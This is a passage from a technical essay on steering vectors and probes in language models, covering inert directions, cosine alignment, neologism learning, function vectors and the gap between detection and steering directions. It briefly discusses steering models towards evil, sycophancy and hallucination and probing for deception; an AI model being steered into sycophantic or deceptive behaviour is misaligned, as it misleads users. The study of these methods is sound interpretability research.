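so v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

For example, suppose that an activation has three numbers and the output depends only on the first two. Adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 5) to the activation then has the same effect on the output, although the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.2. About 96% of the second vector's squared length comes from a component orthogonal to the first vector, but that component doesn't affect the output.

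The proof assumes that the network is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also requires inert directions, which may not exist. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so every direction could affect at least one logit. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to be inert for all of them. The proof does not cover pushes too large for the linear approximation.

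Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inert directions indirectly. They ran 200 prompts through each model, counted the directions in which the activations varied appreciably, and treated the rest as inert. The activations varied appreciably in about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 90% of the directions in either model would have looked inert, regardless of how the model used them. The output could also be highly sensitive to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

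Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim on the models' behaviour. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they built a mean-difference vector from 50 pairs of prompts and compared its effect with that of the same vector plus a random orthogonal one. They measured the difference by Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. It averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and values below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. However, the random vector had length 1 while the steering vector kept its natural length, so the addition may have been small relative to the steering vector. In a further test with varied prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to unreliable classifiers.

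Comparing additions of equal length is more informative. Adding an inert vector would not shift the logits, but adding an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector shifted them 54% to 84% as much as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise another comparison. The orthogonal addition shifted the logits by only 47% to 73% as much as replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. They conclude that orthogonal changes are less disruptive than random ones. But a random vector in thousands of dimensions is already almost orthogonal to the steering vector. Replacing the steering vector causes a larger shift because it removes one vector as well as adding another. If the steering vector shifts the logits by B and the random one shifts them by P in an unrelated direction, the replacement should shift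 them by

√(B² + P²)

This formula predicts all ten of the paper's ratios to within 0.09, without assuming anything special about orthogonal vectors.

Another experiment compared mean-difference vectors with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine of −0.54 but produced text with similar sentiment scores (d = 0.19). This is not strong evidence that very different directions can be equivalent, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had moved sentiment much. The direction of greatest variation also has no natural sign, so there is no reason to expect it to steer towards positive sentiment rather than negative.

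The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the proof does. Random additions change the output, often by a lot, but the changes are spread over many tokens and do not consistently raise or lower any one trait.

Nearly inert vectors exist, but finding them takes a search. *Dreaming Vectors* used an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Gradient descent found a vector that led the oracle to answer that Gemma 2 9B was thinking about birds. With this vector added at length 300, Gemma listed five birds when asked for five animals. A second search also penalised changes to Gemma's final activations on neutral prompts. The resulting vector still led the oracle to give the same answer, but it changed those activations by a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 52 for the first vector, and Gemma listed a dog, a cat and other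 mammals. At length 1,000, the reply became repetitive but still contained no birds.

Other vectors in the same experiments contained off-target content. Most had cosines below 0.05 with mean-difference vectors for the same concepts, and the author estimated that most examples showed the intended effect about 40% of the time. One vector, trained to make the oracle answer that the user was a man, led Gemma to recommend men's clothes for a wedding, but in Dutch, which the training objective had not ruled out.

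Ordinary random noise affects a language model enough for the model to detect it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one sentence in a text, either by adding random numbers or by dropout, which sets some activations to zero. They then asked the model whether a disturbance had occurred and where. All eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, could easily detect and locate it, often with perfect accuracy.

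### How the effect falls with angle

If the unaligned part of a vector overwhelmed the aligned part, the vector's effect should collapse as it rotates away from the concept. Gangloff (2026) tested this in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, using mean-difference vectors for mathematical concepts such as "ring" and steering with directions at 5° to 90° from each vector. Gangloff then ran the unsteered model on the generated text and measured the effect as the change in the model's activations along the original vector.

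| Angle from the concept vector | Cosine | Remainder's share of squared length | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 25% | About 90% |
| 45–60° | 0.71–0.50 | 50–75% | About half |

The effect is roughly proportional to the cosine, even when the remainder makes up most of the vector. If this pattern continued, a vector with a cosine of 0.2 (an angle of 78°) would have about a fifth of the effect.

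Random directions also shifted the readings, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on average across all the concepts, about as much as the concept vectors did. A change in readings is therefore evidence that a vector is correctly named only if the named concept's reading changes more than it does under matched random controls. A judge model detected no concept-specific change in the text from any of these interventions, so the angles describe an effect only on internal readings.

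Gangloff also measured the effect on the output at much lower cosines. For each concept, the study estimated the direction that most increases the logit of the concept's name and computed its cosine with the concept vector. For emotions, the cosine averaged 0.06 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.09 in a 32-billion-parameter one, so more than 99% of a typical vector's squared length was orthogonal to that direction. When Gangloff added the emotion vectors and ranked all tokens by how much their probability rose, the emotion's name still had a median rank between 20 and 60, compared with 3,500 to 106,000 for random directions.

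Mathematical concept vectors had cosines of only about 0.01 to 0.02, and most raised the concept's name much less. Among 48 of these concepts, those with higher cosines had better ranks, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger. A component that makes up less than 1% of a vector can therefore have a clear effect, and its size helps predict the effect's strength.

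A vector with a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02 must be 50 to 100 times as long as the best direction to push the name equally hard. Gangloff measured steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length. Mathematical vectors had a useful effect up to a strength of about 0.55, and by 0.85 the text had broken down. Most of these vectors would have made the model incoherent long before they were strong enough to make it write their concept's name.

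### Perturbation tests

Related experiments tested whether models respond differently to concept directions and arbitrary ones. Small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers, a pattern known as an *activation plateau*. In preliminary tests on three models, much smaller changes were enough to leave the plateau along mean-difference directions for English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell and male versus female than along random directions. The response in later layers also coincided with visible steering. In Qwen3, rotating activations by about 20° towards Mandarin made around 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and later activations changed most at close to the same angle.

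Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for the reason. In theory, a network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles, so each concept interferes slightly with many others. To compute reliably, the network must suppress this interference while letting real signals through. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one concept direction than to an equally large push split among several.

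They rotated activations at layer 2 towards a mixture of two directions, without changing the activations' length, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. If x₁ and x₂ are the displacements along the two directions, their model of the response is

response = F(w₁|x₁|ᵖ + w₂|x₂|ᵖ)

where w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to each direction and F is some function. If p = 2 and the sensitivities are equal, only the total length of the push matters, by Pythagoras. If p is above 2, splitting a push between the directions weakens it.

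For mean-difference directions, p was about 2.3 across six models. It was lower but still above 2 for MELBO vectors and SAE features, and about 2 for random directions and directions of greatest variation. In a toy network whose true concept directions were known, p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from them.

These results suggest that later layers partly suppress a remainder made up of many small unrelated components. The suppression is modest. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 5% larger than a single direction does. Purely for illustration, if the formula applied with equal sensitivities to all 4,096 dimensions of the honesty vector's space, the aligned component would contribute 0.2²·³, or 0.025, to the sum inside F. A remainder spread evenly over the other dimensions would contribute about 0.27, or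 11 times as much. With no suppression, at p = 2, the remainder would contribute 24 times as much as the aligned component.

The later layers would not suppress a remainder that lies along another concept's direction, because they would treat it as a signal. Such a remainder may even determine whether steering works. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) splits a steering vector into a part along the concept's axis, a part in a plane perpendicular to it, and a residual. The axis part pushes the activation towards the concept. The perpendicular part determines whether the model expresses that concept or is diverted by a competing one, and a larger perpendicular part makes the meaning more likely to drift. In this account, the plane differs from one text to the next, so the same remainder could help in one reply and interfere in another.

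### The version that survives

A low cosine alone does not make a vector noise. The coding and emotion vectors both have clear effects despite very low cosines. The noise argument holds for vectors built from too few texts, when independent estimates of the same vector barely agree. For other vectors, a more limited version holds, about how far a researcher can push an activation before the text breaks down.

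Suppose that a concept needs a push of at least s along its reference direction, and that the text stays coherent up to a total length of L. A vector with cosine c pushes at most cL along the reference direction, so it can work only if

c ≥ s/L

Gangloff's models tolerated strengths up to about 0.55. Sofroniew and colleagues used a similar unit in a different model and found that emotion vectors had large effects on behaviour from a strength of about 0.05. If both figures applied to one model, the lowest usable cosine would be 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The honesty vector, with a cosine of 0.2, would need a strength of 0.25, which is well within the limit, while a mathematical concept vector with a cosine of 0.02 would need 2.5, which is far above it.

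The threshold is approximate because L depends on the remainder. The vector could be longer if the remainder had no effect, but a remainder that contained the direction for Dutch could change the language of the reply well before the text became incoherent. The formula also assumes that only the component along the reference direction produces the effect, and the coding vectors give reason to doubt this. To know whether a particular weakly aligned vector is correctly named, a researcher still has to find out what the remainder does.

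## The reply that the concept was poorly defined

An alignment score depends partly on how somebody defined the concept, whether through a reference direction, labelled texts or a written description. A stable, useful direction can score low if that definition doesn't match what the model represents. This is a reply to the noise argument, which is that a low score reflects a fault in the direction.

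According to Anthropic's *persona vectors* page, for example, the evil vector began with a trait's name and description, which a pipeline used to generate contrasting prompts automatically.

### How definitions fail

Some concepts are too broad. Deception, for example, includes white lies, bluffs, forgery and much else. To train probes for it, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 separate types of deception, along with seven control pairs for behaviour that is not deceptive. Suppose that a model represents each type by its own direction, u₁ to u₁₆, and that all of these are at right angles. A vector averaged over the 16 types is

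v = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₆) / 16

The vector's length is √16/16, or 1/4, and its dot product with u₁, the direction for forgery, is 1/16. The cosine between them is therefore only 1/4, even though the vector contains only deception and no noise. For k types, the cosine would be 1/√k.

A single word can also cover behaviours that have little in common. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, such as telling the user "You are fantastic". A model can do either without the other. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that the two are separable inside language models. It also cites a study in which experts largely agreed that unwarranted praise was sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. A vector built from examples of praise could score poorly against a reference direction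 built from examples of agreement, even if both were accurate.

In other cases, the examples contain a *confound*, something that varies along with the concept. If the honest texts are also more formal than the dishonest ones, the mean difference will include formality, and adding more texts of the same kind will not remove it.

Finally, there may be no human word for what the model represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is common. They compare the problem to translating the Korean word *jeong*, which means an affection that develops only over time and can include hate as well as love, so "affection" is a poor translation. Even when a familiar word seems to fit, they recommend a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", to remind readers that the model's concept may differ from ours.

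Hewitt and colleagues also consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a long description can replace a missing word. They accept that this may be possible but argue that short words are easier to use and combine. However, a long description would be enough to name a direction, as long as it was accurate.

### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed this idea into a method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). A language model first looks up each token's vector, called its *embedding*, in a table. *Neologism learning* adds a new token to this table and trains only that token's embedding.

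The new embedding starts as a copy of the one for a neutral word, such as "single". The researchers put the new token into prompts like "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each prompt with two replies, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Gradient descent adjusts the embedding to make the first reply more likely, compared with both the second reply and its own likelihood before training. The new word's meaning therefore comes entirely from the replies that follow it.

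They tested the method on Gemma 3 4B with seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, using 2,100 training examples for each. They measured success by how far the word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training replies:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training replies − ordinary score)

On new questions, the words closed an average of 92% of the gap.

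The new word behaves like any other word in a prompt, so a researcher can ask the model what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call the answer a *self-verbalization*. The model could have made it up, so they check it by *plug-in evaluation*, in which they replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description and see whether the behaviour stays the same. Descriptions based on the model's answers to 12 questions closed 83% of the gap on average. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and the most common ones closed only 25%.

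Some synonyms worked even though people would not have understood them. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

A description can also pass plug-in evaluation without being accurate. The description of the word for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself. Random characters are a wrong answer, but they may not be the kind the word stands for.

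### An evil vector that responds to dread

In 2026, one researcher used neologism learning to find out how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would describe its own steering vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors came from the persona-vector prompts. Steering with the evil vector worked well by the usual measure, as a judge model rated the replies 92.89 out of 100 for evil on average.

The researcher trained one new word on the replies to the original evil prompts and another on replies that the model wrote while steered by the evil vector. The model described the first word as evil. When asked about the second word in many different ways, it mostly described a masochistic existential dread, and evil was a minor part of the description.

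Replies to ordinary prompts that used the second word still scored 80.21 for evil. To measure how strongly these replies matched the vector, the researcher ran them through the unsteered model, averaged their activations at layer 20 and projected the average onto the vector. The projections were more than two standard deviations higher than those for the steered replies. A new steering vector built from the same steered replies did not produce this increase, so the choice of training text does not fully explain it.

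The researcher then tested the description by prompting the model to be "dreadful but not evil" and asking the same questions as before. When asked about becoming powerful, the model called power "a grim mirage". The replies measured about as high on the evil vector as the steered replies, but their average score for evil was only 18.71.

| Vector | How the model described the word trained on steered text | Judge's score for steered replies | Score when prompted for the description without the trait |
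|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | Dread | 92.89 | 18.71 |
| Sycophancy | Warmth | 89.13 | 55.37 |
| Hallucination | Mysticism | Not given | No large drop |

In all three cases, the off-target replies still had high values along the vector. The judge's hallucination scores stayed high partly because the mystical replies corrected a user's false claim and then played along with it, which the judge counted as hallucination. The sycophancy score of 55.37 is hard to interpret because the model may have stayed sycophantic despite the prompt, or the judge may have treated warmth itself as somewhat sycophantic.

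The evil result shows that a high reading on the vector is poor evidence of evil, but not that "dread" is the right name for the vector. A prompt for replies that were "evil but not dreadful" produced only slightly lower readings than a prompt for "dreadful but not evil" replies, so the vector responds to both. Replies produced with the word also scored far higher for evil than the "dreadful but not evil" replies, which suggests the word meant more than dread.

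Commenters proposed another explanation. One said the texts used to build the vector sounded like a film villain, or a drama student playing one, whereas really evil people mostly talk like everybody else, with a little more sanctimony. If so, the vector may represent its examples accurately, and the mistake was calling those examples evil.

The same commenter suggested that the sycophancy vector might be closer to infatuation or an eagerness to please. When the researcher asked for synonyms of the sycophancy word, the model gave "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels". The commenter also cited Anthropic (2026), which found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotions influence what it writes. According to the commenter, strengthening the "loving" vector in that study increased sycophancy.

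The evidence for the film-villain explanation is mixed. The "dreadful but not evil" reply about power is melodramatic, so its theatrical style could explain its high reading. But the model described the word trained on the original villainous replies simply as evil, and we might expect it to have mentioned melodrama if it had represented those texts mainly that way. The experiment did not compare theatrical replies with plain-spoken ones, so it cannot show whether style explains the readings.

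### Month-shift vectors that did another task

Unlike the question of what counts as evil, the question of which month comes three months after February has only one correct answer. Another 2026 experiment used shifts of this kind to study *function vectors*, which represent a task instead of a concept. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B examples such as March → June and April → July, then averaged the outputs of the attention heads that contributed most to the task. Adding the resulting vector to a prompt containing only "February" was supposed to make the model answer "May".

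They built vectors for all 12 possible shifts, from 0 to 11 months. They also varied which months appeared in the examples, while keeping the number of examples in each prompt the same. The vectors passed three standard checks:

- The model could perform the task from the examples.
- Vectors built from separate halves of the prompts had cosines of at least 0.98.
- Adding even the worst set of vectors raised the model's accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

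But many of the vectors did not perform the intended shift. They made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the size of the shift. The researchers measured this with a margin:

margin = share of correct answers − share of neighbouring months

A margin of +1 means the vector always performs the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is the same month or one of its neighbours.

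| Months used in the examples | Average number of different months per prompt | Accuracy from examples on the hardest shift | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

The margin fell as the examples became less diverse. With the September–December vectors, 95% of the answers were neighbouring months. When the question named one of those four months, every answer was a neighbouring month, so unfamiliar months in the questions were not the only reason the vectors failed.

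These vectors passed the accuracy check because it averaged over all 12 shifts. A model that got shifts of 0, 1 and 11 right and every other shift wrong would score 3/12, or 0.25, almost exactly the accuracy the researchers measured. The wrong vectors did better on the other two checks. Using fewer months made the task easier to perform from examples, and it raised the agreement between vectors from separate halves of the prompts from 0.980 to at least 0.991.

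The experiment partly supports the reply that the concept was poorly defined. The task's name was clear, but a narrow set of examples produced a vector for something else. The researchers suggest that so few distinct inputs leave the task underdetermined.

Yet the model itself performed the correct shift from those same examples, even for months that did not appear in them. The examples therefore defined the task well enough for the model, and the error arose when the researchers turned its activations into a vector. They tried 672 settings of layer and strength, and none helped. A second extraction method gave negative margins for every set of months, including the full one. A better definition would not necessarily fix a method that fails to capture the task. The results come from one small model and one family of tasks, so example diversity may matter less elsewhere.

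### When the training examples disagree

If a definition combines several behaviours, the training examples may pull the vector in different directions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) raised this possibility in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* after testing vectors on 40 datasets, most of them about models' personalities and opinions. For several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the questions. Steering tended to be difficult on the same datasets in both Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, which suggests that the datasets were part of the problem.

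Some of the failures came from the answer format. Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", and for some datasets towards "B" than towards "A", although the researchers had balanced these options in the training data. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggested that some of these behaviours might not have a linear representation, or that what people call one behaviour might be several in the model's representation.

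Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how closely the training examples agree. For each training question, let Δᵢ be the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the activation for the answer that doesn't. The steering vector s is the average of these n differences. *Directional agreement* is their average cosine with s:

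agreement = (1/n) × [cos(Δ₁, s) + … + cos(Δₙ, s)]

Across 36 datasets in Llama 2-7B-Chat, higher agreement predicted larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Steering backfired on about a third of the questions overall, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

Braun's thesis includes measurements that give a sense of how much agreement varies. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average. In the hardest, they were more than four times as long. If every difference has the same length ℓ, the formula for agreement simplifies to

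agreement = |s| / ℓ

because the average of the dot products Δᵢ·s is s·s, or |s|². Agreement was therefore roughly 0.5 in the easiest datasets and below 0.25 in the hardest. The differences within each dataset had fairly similar lengths, so this approximation is reasonable.

Poor definition could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a dataset for one behaviour has an agreement of 0.5. If its examples were instead split equally among four behaviours with perpendicular directions, the average vector would be half as long and agreement would fall to 0.25. But agreement would also be low if the model represented a single behaviour differently from one question to the next. Estimation noise is a less likely explanation, because vectors built from 200 to 500 examples hardly changed when Braun and colleagues drew new samples.

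Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they steered about equally well, which is some evidence against the reply that the concept was poorly defined. Some of the prompts added explicit instructions or five worked examples, which should have made the intended behaviour clearer. But behaviours that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard to steer with all seven. Braun concludes that unreliable steering depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, not on the wording of the prompt.

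This is good evidence that the wording was not to blame, at least for one model and multiple-choice questions. It is weaker evidence about the examples, because all seven prompt types used the same datasets, and a dataset that combined four behaviours would have combined them under every prompt. A more direct test would divide a hard dataset into the suspected behaviours and build a vector for each. If the poor definition was the problem, agreement should rise within each part, and each vector should steer new questions of its own kind more reliably.

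### Accurate probes for the wrong concept

A confound can also inflate a direction's score. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes* with ResNet50, an image classifier. Images are convenient here because researchers can change the background without changing the object.

The researchers trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. For "horse", for example, they then collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to distinguish these images from other images without horses. None of the second probe's training images contained a horse, so it could learn only what tends to accompany horses, such as grass.

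On the real task, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average and the second probes 74%. The two probes for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, while the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine of 0.44. The ordinary probes had evidently learned a lot about the objects' usual surroundings.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that did not contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained probes with a more precise definition of the concept, using outlines that showed exactly where each object was. These probes scored lower than ordinary ones on normal images (63%) but higher with random backgrounds (59%), which was the more important test.

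Collecting more images of the same kind did not help mean-difference probes much. If 99 out of 100 pictures of horses include grass, a single horse on a beach hardly changes the average. A researcher who suspects a confound therefore needs both the training and test sets to include examples that break the association.

### Testing a new definition

Saying that the concept was poorly defined can excuse any low score. If an honesty vector fails on honesty, someone can say that it really represents candour, and if it fails on candour, they can suggest bluntness. A new definition counts as evidence only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The direction should score higher for the new concept than for the old one or other plausible alternatives, on texts that nobody used to choose the new concept.

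To test "evil", "dread" and "theatrical speech" as candidate names for the evil vector, a researcher would define each one, then collect new replies covering all eight combinations of the three being present or absent. A plain-spoken evil reply might calmly explain how to keep the money from a lost wallet. A theatrical but harmless one might describe a soup recipe in the style of a stage tragedy. People who don't know the vector's readings would check that each reply belongs in its group.

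Suppose that evil and dread each raise the average reading by one standard deviation, theatrical speech raises it by three, and these effects add together. These invented numbers illustrate why all eight combinations matter. The table gives the detection score (AUROC) for each name, assuming readings within each group follow a bell curve.

| Name | Theatrical replies with only this quality, compared with plain ordinary replies | All eight combinations |
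|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Dread | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Theatrical speech | 0.98 | 0.96 |

In the first comparison, the evil and dreadful replies are also theatrical, so all three names appear to fit very well, and theatrical speech ranks last. With all eight combinations of the three traits, theatrical speech is clearly the best name. The published experiment with dreadful replies was closer to the first comparison, so it could not rule out theatrical style.

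The researcher can test the cosine in the same way by building a reference direction for each name from half of the new replies. Suppose that the three reference directions are at right angles, that the differences behind them are equally long, and that the evil vector has no other components. Its cosines with the three are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3, and their squares must add up to 1, so

cosines = 1/√11, 1/√11 and 3/√11 = 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90

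Changing the name from "evil" to "theatrical speech" would raise the cosine from 0.30 to 0.90. If the cosine with theatrical speech were also about 0.3, the new definition would have failed, and the researcher should not rewrite the description to fit the same replies.

A test of the vector's effect on behaviour should also focus on cases where the names predict different results. The month-shift margin did this by leaving out shifts where the two candidate tasks gave similar answers. The choice of baseline also matters. In the same experiment, thresholds based on random data were about 150 times too low for two of the tests and 100 times too high for another, compared with thresholds based on real vectors with shuffled labels.

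Trying many names makes it easier to find one that seems to fit. Cosines between the 500 Gemma concept vectors, for example, had a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. If they follow a bell curve and the names are roughly independent, the best of 100 arbitrary names would typically have a cosine of about

0.032 + 2.5 × 0.281 = 0.73

New texts would not remove this match, because the concepts really do overlap. The new name has to fit better than the names of similar concepts. For example, "warmth" would have to fit better than "empathy".

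The same standard can apply when no human word fits. In a chess study that Hewitt and colleagues describe, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. For an unnamed direction in a language model, the researcher could show people texts with high and low readings and ask them to sort new ones. If people sorted the new texts better after seeing these examples than they could using any existing word, the direction would represent something that people can recognise.

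## Why the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best for steering

A probe and a steering vector for the same concept can both be sound and still have a low cosine, even when the concept is well defined and there is plenty of data. The probe has to separate texts with the concept from texts without it, while the steering vector has to change an activation the way the concept does. The best directions for these two tasks can be almost perpendicular.

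### Filters and patterns

Suppose that two of the numbers in an activation depend on honesty and formality:

h₁ = honesty + 3 × formality

h₂ = formality

To read honesty, a probe must cancel the formality in h₁. The weights (1, −3) do this, because h₁ − 3h₂ = honesty. But when a text becomes more honest and its formality stays the same, only h₁ changes, so the activation moves along (1, 0). The cosine between these two directions is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The probe's largest weight in magnitude is on h₂, which by itself contains no information about honesty.

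Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises honesty and changes nothing else. Adding a positive multiple of (1, −3) also raises honesty, but it lowers formality by 0.3 units for every unit of honesty gained.

Brain researchers face the same problem when they interpret recordings from many sensors. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguished a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal, from a *pattern*, the way the signal appears in the measurements. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue needs to know where a function originates, and a filter can mislead them because some of its weights only cancel noise.

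A filter w can be converted into a pattern with the covariance matrix of the activations, Σₕ, which records how the numbers vary together:

pattern ∝ Σₕ w

If honesty and formality vary independently and by equal amounts, multiplying (1, −3) by this matrix gives (1, 0), as it should.

### Two directions with a cosine of 0.20

A probe can differ from the mean difference even when there is nothing to cancel. Suppose that the average activation on honest texts minus the average on dishonest texts is

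Δμ = (5, 0.5)

Within each group the two numbers vary independently, with variances of 25 and 0.25. The best linear probe, called the *Fisher discriminant*, divides each part of the difference by its variance:

w = (5/25, 0.5/0.25) = (0.2, 2)

The cosine between the two is

(5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2) / (5.02 × 2.01) = 0.20

Yet the probe separates the groups better. Its average readings for the two groups are 1.41 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.01 for readings along the mean difference. If the readings are normally distributed, the detection score (AUROC) is 0.84 for the probe and 0.76 for the mean difference. Each number alone separates the groups by exactly one standard deviation, so a detector should rely on both equally. The mean difference gives the second number almost no weight because its values are small.

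The probe direction is worse for steering. Adding (5, 0.5) moves the average dishonest activation to the average honest one. A step of the same length along the probe direction is (0.5, 5), which covers a tenth of the gap in the first number and ten times the gap in the second. This moves the second number ten standard deviations, far outside the range the model normally produces.

The cosine between the mean difference and the best probe, like any cosine, changes if the coordinates are stretched unequally. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns both directions into (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0.20 to 1.

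Which direction steers better depends on how later layers respond, not on geometry alone. If those layers measure honesty exactly as the probe does, a push along the probe direction would raise their measurement about five times as much as a push of the same length along the mean difference.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared both kinds of direction in image classifiers, where a concept's true effect on the activations can be measured. They made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, for example by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion, and used the difference between the two activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on three datasets, the mean-difference direction was closer to this true direction than the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept were, although those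 weights separated the images better.

### An early comparison on happiness

Language-model researchers noticed the difference between the best directions for detecting and steering in 2023. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a project from the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, describes tests of several ways to build a direction for happiness in Llama-2-7b-chat. The data were pairs of sentences describing two situations, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, someone forgets a mask when visiting a pet store, which is more pleasant than forgetting it when visiting a nursing home.

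The direction found by logistic regression identified the more pleasant sentence most accurately, about 83% of the time. Subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" gave about 78%, and random directions gave around 60%. But the logistic-regression direction had a low cosine similarity with all the others at the middle layer where the researchers compared them, and in later layers it steered the sentiment of new text significantly worse than most of them.

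In the third test, the researchers ablated each direction and then trained a new classifier on different sentences to see whether it could still identify the more pleasant situation. Ablating the logistic-regression direction made no visible difference. Ablating the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts.

In the worked example above, ablating Δμ makes the averages of the two groups equal, so a linear classifier can no longer tell them apart. Ablating the probe direction instead leaves 98% of the distance between the averages, and a new probe could still separate the groups by 0.99 standard deviations.

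The researchers suspected that logistic regression had picked up spurious correlations, which help classify these sentences but don't affect the output. They may be right, but a probe that used no spurious correlations could also have failed these tests. This is because weights that cancel unrelated variation improve detection without indicating the direction in which the concept changes the activation.

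### From the best probe to the mean difference

Comparing two fixed directions shows only which of them does better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead tested a whole series of directions running from one to the other:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the covariance within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the formula adjusts fully for the covariance, as a good probe does. As λ grows, the adjustment fades and the direction approaches the mean difference. For the worked example, the series looks like this:

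| λ | Cosine with the mean difference | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1.01 |

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 such directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group. They used true and false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for truthfulness, and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. The steering effect was the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive over negative words.

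Steering more strongly increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so all directions were compared at strengths that caused the same small change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

| | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best detection score (AUROC) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 |
| λ of the best directions for detection | 0.3τ–3τ | τ–3τ |
| λ of the best directions for steering | 32τ–316τ | 10τ–32τ |
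| Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 76–100% |
| Advantage of the best intermediate direction over the mean difference | 1–10% | 27–56% |

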